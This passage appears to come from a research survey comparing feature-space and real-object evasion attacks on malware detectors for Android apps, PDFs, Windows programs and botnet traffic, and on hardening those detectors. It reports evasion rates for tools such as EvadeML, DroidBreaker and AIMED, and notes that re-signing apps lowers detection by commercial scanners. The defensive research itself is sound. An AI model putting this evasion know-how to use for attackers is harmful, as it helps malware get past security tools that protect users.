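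With a budget of one feature, the feature-space attack only lowers the score to 0.2 and fails, while code A reaches −0.2. With a budget of two, the feature-space attack could add both the feature worth −0.8 and the one worth −0.5. It would then reach −0.3, which is lower than the real app's score because it avoids the +0.1 side effect. The small budget therefore caused the understatement, and the real attack got around that limit through the helpful side effect. If the budget had allowed two features but the search had found only one, the optimizer would have been the cause.

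Pierazzi and colleagues make the general version of this point. They argue that a maximum-confidence feature-space attack, which lowers the score as far as the constraints Ω permit, is never weaker than the real attack. The reason is the same as for their theorem that a real attack requires a feature-space one: correct constraints must permit the finished object's total change, δ + η. Therefore

min h(x + δ′) ≤ h(x + δ + η),

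where the minimum is over every change δ′ that Ω permits. Helpful side effects can't break this inequality, because the feature-space attack could have chosen the same features deliberately.

The argument is correct, but only if the constraints are complete and the optimizer finds the true minimum. For a linear detector, finding the minimum is easy if the attacker can add any feature independently, because the attacker can add every absent feature with a negative weight. Most neural networks have no such shortcut, so a feature-space attack on one may stop well above the minimum.

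A maximum-confidence attack may also be too permissive to be useful. The detectors of Pierazzi and colleagues had 10,000 features, and an attack without a budget could add every feature that looks benign. It would probably evade detection on almost every sample, but the resulting vectors would look nothing like that of an app with 50 features. Researchers avoid this by setting a budget, but the budget can exclude real apps.

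The clearest evidence about budgets comes from the Android data. The finished apps in the 2026 rerun differed from the originals by an average of 20.7 features for DREBIN and 26.6 for Sec-SVM. A cap of 20, like the one Grosse and co-authors used in 2017, would therefore exclude many apps that an attacker could build. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize that cap as unrealistic, and Pendlebury argues that limits on the number of changed features are inappropriate for real apps.

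However, a cap that excludes some real apps doesn't necessarily make the feature-space evasion rate too low. In the rerun, the feature-space attack needed only 1.0 feature on average for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, so a cap of 20 features would probably have stopped it on few samples, if any. A cap of five would have stopped it on at least some Sec-SVM samples, while all the transplanted apps evaded detection.

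Pendlebury's results suggest that a cap of 20 features only slightly understates the evasion rate for DREBIN. Feature-space attacks that could add up to 20 features succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 98% for one insertion and 100% for two. The difference is at most five percentage points, and the two experiments divided the data differently. So the evidence is strong that a feature cap misrepresents the attacker's effort, but these studies don't show that it greatly understates the evasion rate.

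They also do not isolate helpful side effects. To do so, a researcher would have to score each sample twice, once with only the intended features and once as a finished app, and count the samples that evade only when finished. Comparing average scores would not be enough, because side effects could help some samples evade detection and make others easier to detect.

A weak optimizer is unlikely to explain these Android results, because both detectors are linear and their weights show which features to add. The evidence for weak optimizers as a cause comes from other fields. For example, an older gradient attack evaded the phishing-address detector on about 2% of samples, while an improved attack evaded it on 88%.

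### Side effects that the model does not include

Some side effects of changing an app don't appear in the feature vector. For example, anyone who changes an Android app has to sign it again, which gives it a new certificate and a new hash (a short code that identifies the exact file). DREBIN's features don't capture this change, but a commercial scanner that recognizes known files or certificates might.

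Scano and colleagues tested malicious apps on about 70 scanners hosted by VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the scanners detected the original apps. When the researchers signed the apps again without changing the code, this fell to 22%. After their full attack, which also changed the code, it fell to 13%. So signing the apps again accounts for roughly five points of the 14-point drop in detection.

This directly measures a helpful side effect that a feature-space model of DREBIN could not have predicted. The scanners also use methods other than machine learning, and the benefit may have come entirely from those, so the result doesn't reveal a weakness in machine learning. A study of real files should therefore include a control like this one, or researchers may credit the attack on the classifier with evasion that any rebuilt file would have achieved.

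### Apps that evade but no longer work

Pierazzi and colleagues checked that their apps still worked by installing and starting them on an emulator, but acknowledged that this test couldn't cover every part of a program. Scano and colleagues used a stricter test. They ran each original and modified app on a phone for four minutes, looked for fatal errors, and checked whether the modified app still made the same kinds of calls to Android.

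| Attack (2026 tests, white-box) | Built and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Kept its observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, second fix | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

After the first fix, every app evaded and none worked. The rewriting tool had added copies of Android's own classes with a setting that the phone rejected when the app started. Removing the unnecessary classes solved this, but 18 of the 50 apps still behaved differently from the originals. (The text of the paper gives 38 working apps instead of the table's 32.)

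These results don't prove that the apps from the original experiment were broken. Pierazzi and colleagues built most of their apps without errors, but the same published code could build almost none in 2026, so the software or the apps had evidently changed. The phone also ran Android 11, which came out after the original study.

The behaviour test could also be too strict or too lenient. An app fails if it doesn't make a call that the original made, even if that call has nothing to do with the malicious function. An app could also pass after losing a malicious function that the original didn't use during the four-minute test. Of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed, two would have broken even if rebuilt without changes, and the monitoring software could not fully follow the other two.

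Taking the test at face value, the realizable evasion rate is about 64% for the repaired transplantation attack and 92% for DroidBreaker. The feature-space attack evaded both detectors every time, so it overstated the success of these attacks by about 36 and 8 percentage points. If 38 of the transplanted apps worked, the overstatement for the transplantation attack would be 24 points. The two attacks differ largely because of engineering, since DroidBreaker changed an average of 8.6 components per app (such as permissions and function calls) and the transplantation attack changed 913.5.

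Scano and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on apps from 2020 to 2022, using detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019. With up to 40 queries per app, DroidBreaker evaded DREBIN 96% of the time and Sec-SVM 95% of the time. After adjusting for apps that stopped working, they estimate rates of 88% and 87%. AdvDroidZero, an attack from 2023, reached only 31% and 33% on the same apps, or 18% and 19% after the adjustment. Its unadjusted rates on the older apps were much higher, at 84% and 89%.

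## Does hardening against feature-space attacks stop real ones?

Defenders also use feature-space attacks to harden their own detectors, by adding the evading vectors to the training data with the label "malicious" and retraining. Hardening on real objects is much slower. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that AIMED takes about 45 seconds to produce one modified Windows program, while PGD takes 0.002 seconds per vector. At those speeds, the 1,500 examples in their malware experiment would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

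Researchers test whether feature-space examples, which are easier to produce, are good enough for hardening a detector. They harden one copy on feature-space examples and another on real ones, then run the real attack against both. If both copies resist it equally well, the two kinds of attack probably exploit the same weaknesses.

Comparing evasion rates doesn't show whether hardening against feature-space attacks stops real ones. Suppose a PDF detector wrongly classifies a file as benign if it has a long author name or many fonts. A feature-space attack adds long author names, a real attack adds fonts, and both always evade detection. The overstatement is zero, but retraining on the feature-space examples corrects only the error with author names, so the real attack still works. Now suppose both attacks add long author names, and the feature-space attack still always evades detection but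 the real one succeeds on only 20% of files. The overstatement is 80 points, yet feature-space hardening might stop the real attack completely.

### PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, ran this test on four PDF detectors. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a file contains. A structural path is the chain of references from the document's root to an object, such as a script. The other two are versions of PDFRate with 135 features. One uses the features' numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

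The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously, and builds the next generation from the most promising variants. The feature-space attack changes one randomly chosen feature at a time to minimize

Q(x) = f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖².

Here f(x) is the detector's score, x₀ is the original malicious vector, and λ sets the penalty for moving far from it.

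In each of several rounds of hardening, the researchers attacked the current detector, added the resulting vectors to the training data and retrained. Because EvadeML was slow, they gave it only 40 malicious files per round, while the feature-space attack started from all 5,586 malicious files in the training data. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the share of those files that EvadeML could not get past each detector.

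| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space hardening | Feature-space hardening, conserved features fixed | Hardening on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Ordinary feature-space hardening helped SL2013 and Hidost considerably, but EvadeML, a real attack, still evaded SL2013 on 38% of the files and Hidost on 30%. A shortage of training examples can't explain this, because hardening on EvadeML did better with only 40 files per round. For the numerical version of PDFRate, feature-space hardening worked slightly better than hardening on EvadeML.

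At low false-alarm rates, that protection made the numerical PDFRate noticeably worse at detecting unaltered malware. Hardening on EvadeML caused almost no such drop.

The first column also corrects an earlier result. EvadeML had been reported to evade SL2013 on every file, but Tong and colleagues found a bug that made EvadeML score the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, SL2013 still caught 16% of the files.

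### What fixing a few features changed

Tong and colleagues then improved the feature-space attack by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. One example in SL2013 is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. They found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, seven among Hidost's 961 and four in the zero-or-not version of PDFRate. They defined conserved features only for binary data, so the numerical PDFRate has no result in that column.

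The improved attack minimizes the same Q(x) but leaves the conserved features at their original values. Hardening against it raised SL2013's detection of EvadeML's files from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. Both detectors also did better on unaltered files than they did after ordinary feature-space hardening.

An invented example suggests why. Suppose a malicious PDF has no author name and contains a script that runs when the file is opened. An unrestricted attack removes the script from the feature vector, which then describes a harmless file. Retraining on this vector teaches the detector that a harmless file without an author is malware. If the script has to stay, the attack must make some other change, such as adding an author name. Retraining then teaches the detector that the script is suspicious even when the file has an author.

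The right features are hard to pick by statistics or intuition. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to pick SL2013's eight most useful features, only three were conserved. When they held only the JavaScript-related features fixed, SL2013 caught all of EvadeML's files, but Hidost caught only 53%.

Conserved features alone are also not enough for a detector. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware even at a setting that flagged 4% of benign files.

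### Other attacks on the hardened PDF detectors

When Tong and colleagues tried other attacks, the detectors hardened on EvadeML often did badly. In most cases, all the examples from MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded them. The detectors hardened with conserved features fixed caught all of MalGAN's examples. An improved version of the mimicry attack on PDFRate also largely evaded the numerical PDFRate that had been very robust to EvadeML, but not the copy hardened in feature space.

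Another attack exploited a flaw in how the researchers' copy of PDFRate reads files. The numerical version hardened on EvadeML caught 30% of the attack files, and the version hardened in feature space caught all of them.

These results are a good argument for feature-space hardening, with two reservations. MalGAN's examples were feature vectors, which Tong and colleagues counted as realizable because the attack only adds features. The feature-space attack also started from thousands of files, while EvadeML started from 40, so the broader protection may have come partly from the greater variety of examples. The study didn't test hardening on several real attacks at once.

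### Botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that hardening gave complete protection in one field and none in another. They hardened neural networks that detect three botnets in the CTU-13 dataset and attacked them with FENCE, the constrained attack described earlier. They also hardened their random forest for Windows malware and attacked it with AIMED. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught.

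| Detector and final attack | No hardening | Hardened on PGD | Hardened on constrained vectors (MoEvA2) | Hardened on the final attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 95.2% |

None of the botnet vectors PGD produced satisfied the domain constraints, but hardening a classifier on them stopped FENCE completely. The two attacks changed the vectors in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For Neris, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

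However, FENCE doesn't send traffic, so the botnet result shows only that invalid vectors can replace valid ones in hardening. The detectors also varied in quality, and the one for Rbot had an AUC of only 63.5%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious sample above a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%. The study doesn't report how many false alarms the hardened detectors raised at the setting where they caught every attack.

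For Windows malware, hardening on AIMED stopped about 80% of the evasions that had succeeded before, while hardening on PGD stopped about 2%. Following the domain constraints made no difference. Increasing the number of feature-space examples from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't help either. (In a third test, on text classifiers, hardening on misspelled words gave partial protection against an attack that substitutes synonyms.)

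The Windows attacks had a cosine similarity of only 0.39. PGD made tiny changes to almost every feature, while MoEvA2 changed only features related to byte frequencies. AIMED changed those too, along with many features that describe imported functions.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they never will, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The larger training set contained more examples of the same small changes, whereas AIMED moved the vectors much farther. A feature-space attack that made large changes to the imports might have hardened the classifier better, even if its vectors were unrealizable. So it's unclear how much of the failure was due to a lack of realism and how much to a small perturbation budget.

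The success of hardening on AIMED may also not extend to other attacks. AIMED changed 266 features in every file, so the forest could have learned to recognize traces of this particular tool. The researchers didn't test the hardened forest against a different attack on Windows files.

### Where the 96-point gap comes from

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to three Android detectors: DREBIN, MaMaDroid, and a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. MaMaDroid is a random forest whose features are the probabilities that code in one part of an app is followed by code in another. The malware came from the original 2014 DREBIN dataset, so it was already old.

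As in the PDF study, the researchers used 40 malicious samples for hardening on each real attack and 100 others for testing. They also hardened the detectors on two feature-space attacks, the one Tong and colleagues had used and one that changes random features until the detector makes a mistake. The next table gives the share of the 100 modified apps that each detector caught. Paired numbers are for the two feature-space attacks, in that order.

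| Detector | What the real attack changed | No hardening | Feature-space hardening | Hardening on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Random code features | 65% | 80%, 69% | 90% |
| DREBIN | Text strings in the code | 80% | 78%, 85% | 92% |
| DREBIN | All permission requests | 42% | 53%, 55% | 88% |
| DREBIN | Random permission requests | 47% | 59%, 53% | 84% |
| Neural network | Random code features | 77% | 74%, 78% | 80% |
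| Neural network | Text strings in the code | 84% | 84%, 83% | 84% |
| Neural network | All permission requests | 61% | 50%, 62% | 88% |
| Neural network | Random permission requests | 59% | 51%, 63% | 81% |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, at random | 0% | 0%, 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, guided by statistics | 0% | 0%, 0% | 96% |

The abstract's gap of up to 96% comes from the last row, where the detection rate is 96% after hardening on the real attack and 0% after feature-space hardening. This gap compares two hardened detectors, so it doesn't mean that a feature-space attack overstated real evasion by 96 percentage points.

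The gap is so large because the real attack moves code to other parts of the app, which shifts probability from one MaMaDroid feature to another. The feature-space attacks changed features one by one, without moving probability between them. Berger and colleagues take this as evidence that feature-space attacks can't imitate the real one. But they tested only two general-purpose attacks, and an attack that moved probability between features might have imitated the real one much more closely.

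Results for the other detectors are less extreme. In one case, feature-space hardening lowered the neural network's detection of apps with altered permission requests from 61% to 50%. Differences of two or three points mean little, because when the researchers retested the unhardened network for another experiment, its four detection rates (76%, 85%, 58% and 57%) differed from those in the table by up to three points.

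Hardening on a real attack didn't always help either. Hardening the neural network on the attack that changes text strings brought no improvement and lowered its detection of the attack on all permission requests by seven points.

### Why realizable examples help only sometimes

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that such studies vary too few factors at once. Their framework, Rubik, varies the dataset, features, type of model, perturbation budget and share of adversarial examples. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors, using adversarial examples throughout training instead of adding a batch afterwards.

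They also subtract the detection rate of an unhardened model from that of the hardened one, because some detectors resist an attack before any hardening. To compare detectors with different starting points, they use

relative gain = 100 × (R_hardened − R_original) / (100 − R_original),

where R is the percentage of adversarial examples that the detector catches. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% and a rise from 0% to 50% both have a relative gain of 50%, since each stops half of the attacks that used to succeed.

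In one experiment, hardening a neural network with DREBIN's features on the transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues raised detection of that attack by 63.6 points. It raised detection of EvadeDroid, another attack that copies code from benign apps, by only 0.3 points. Hardening the same kind of network on an unconstrained saliency attack raised detection by 59.3 points for transplantation and 48.4 points for EvadeDroid. The unrealizable examples therefore gave nearly as much protection against transplantation and far more against EvadeDroid.

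The results also depended on the feature set. RAMDA has far fewer features than DREBIN, and the average app has a larger share of them. When Bostani and colleagues hardened a linear model on EvadeDroid, detection of the transplantation attack rose by 31.7 points with RAMDA's features but only 0.5 points with DREBIN's. They suggest that adversarial examples cover more of the vulnerable region when there are fewer features.

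Realizable examples had a clearer advantage on unaltered apps. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector (2024) | No hardening | PGD | Saliency attack | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN features, neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN features, linear model | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| RAMDA features, neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA features, linear model | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

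The neural networks could learn from unrealizable examples with little harm to their ordinary performance, but the linear models could not. Bostani and colleagues think these examples create an artificial overlap between malware and benign apps. A linear model has one straight boundary, so moving that boundary to catch unrealizable examples also changes how the model classifies real apps.

They also found that using more unrealizable examples often made neural networks more robust, while results for the Windows forest stayed flat. These findings are compatible because the forest was a different kind of model and its examples contained only small changes.

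In the Rubik experiments, Bostani and colleagues worked out in advance how each real code change would alter an app's features, then applied those alterations to the feature vectors instead of building an app for each example. This cut the time per example from over 200 seconds to about one second. They seem to have tested the detectors in the same way, since each robustness test on 1,000 malware samples took about 13 minutes, or under a second each. The results are good evidence about which changes to train on, but they don't account for modified apps that would fail to build or run.

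### Hardening on the changes an attacker can make

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, hardened a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a Windows program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the system functions it used. The researchers listed the changes an attacker could make to the report without breaking the program. An attacker can add entries of any kind and replace most of them, but can't remove any.

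Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning. A program tries permitted changes to a report, receives a reward when the model labels the report benign, and learns which changes work. The researchers then retrain the model on the altered reports and repeat the process for 15 rounds.

| Hardening | Evasion, up to 1,000 changes | Evasion, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
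|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient attack on the features | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report had about 1,000 entries, so these budgets were generous. For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against the hardened model and ran the attacker on reports they had set aside. This was stricter than reusing the examples from hardening, which would have resembled the training data and made the model look more robust than it was.

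AutoRobust edits the reports rather than rebuilding the programs. The researchers estimate that running every modified program would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. For a few programs, they checked that the changes were possible in practice. AutoRobust is therefore a constrained feature-space attack by the definitions used here. Its success suggests that hardening doesn't require real objects if the constraints describe the attacker's abilities well.

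The paper also proves that if the best possible attacker with a given set of changes succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model is robust to those changes with probability p. This is correct but close to a definition, and nobody knows whether the trained attacker was the best possible one. The 0% is therefore an estimate for one set of changes and one kind of search, and an attacker who finds a change outside that set may still succeed.

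More recent results support that caution. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to attack Android detectors with a fixed collection of code fragments from benign apps. It compared this attack with the transplantation attack, which chose from the same fragments but always took the one that seemed to lower the detector's score most. Hardening detectors on REPLICANT kept the success rates of both attacks below 17%, while hardening them on the transplantation attack left them more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT.

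Since both attacks could make the same changes, realizability can't explain the difference. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples, which they collected throughout its training, not only after it had learned to evade. They also found that the protection weakened when the attacker gained code fragments that the defender hadn't used. As in the Rubik experiments, they calculated in advance how real code changes would affect the features.

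### What hardening does to the overstatement

Feature-space results can understate the success of real attacks on a hardened classifier. SL2013 is a likely example. Researchers hardened it against a feature-space attack until the attack found no new evading vectors or they reached a set number of rounds. EvadeML still evaded the hardened detector on 38% of the 100 test files. If the feature-space attack succeeded on almost none of those files after hardening, its result would understate the threat by about 38 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the gap for Hidost would be about 30 points.

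These are estimates because Tong and colleagues don't report how often the feature-space attack succeeded after hardening. Berger and colleagues don't report this either. Their hardened MaMaDroid missed every app modified by the real attacks, so if the feature-space attacks had failed completely against it, they would have understated the real attacks' success rate by 100 percentage points.

The feature-space attack on SL2013 could always have produced the feature vectors of EvadeML's files, but it favored small changes and found other vectors first. Hardening trained SL2013 to detect those other vectors, but many that EvadeML could reach still evaded it.

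A low feature-space evasion rate is therefore especially weak evidence of robustness when the detector has trained on examples from the same attack. Researchers could measure the overstatement by running a feature-space attack and a real attack on the detector before and after hardening. The hardening studies on PDF files, Windows programs and Android apps report only parts of that comparison, and none tested phishing pages or traffic sent over a network.
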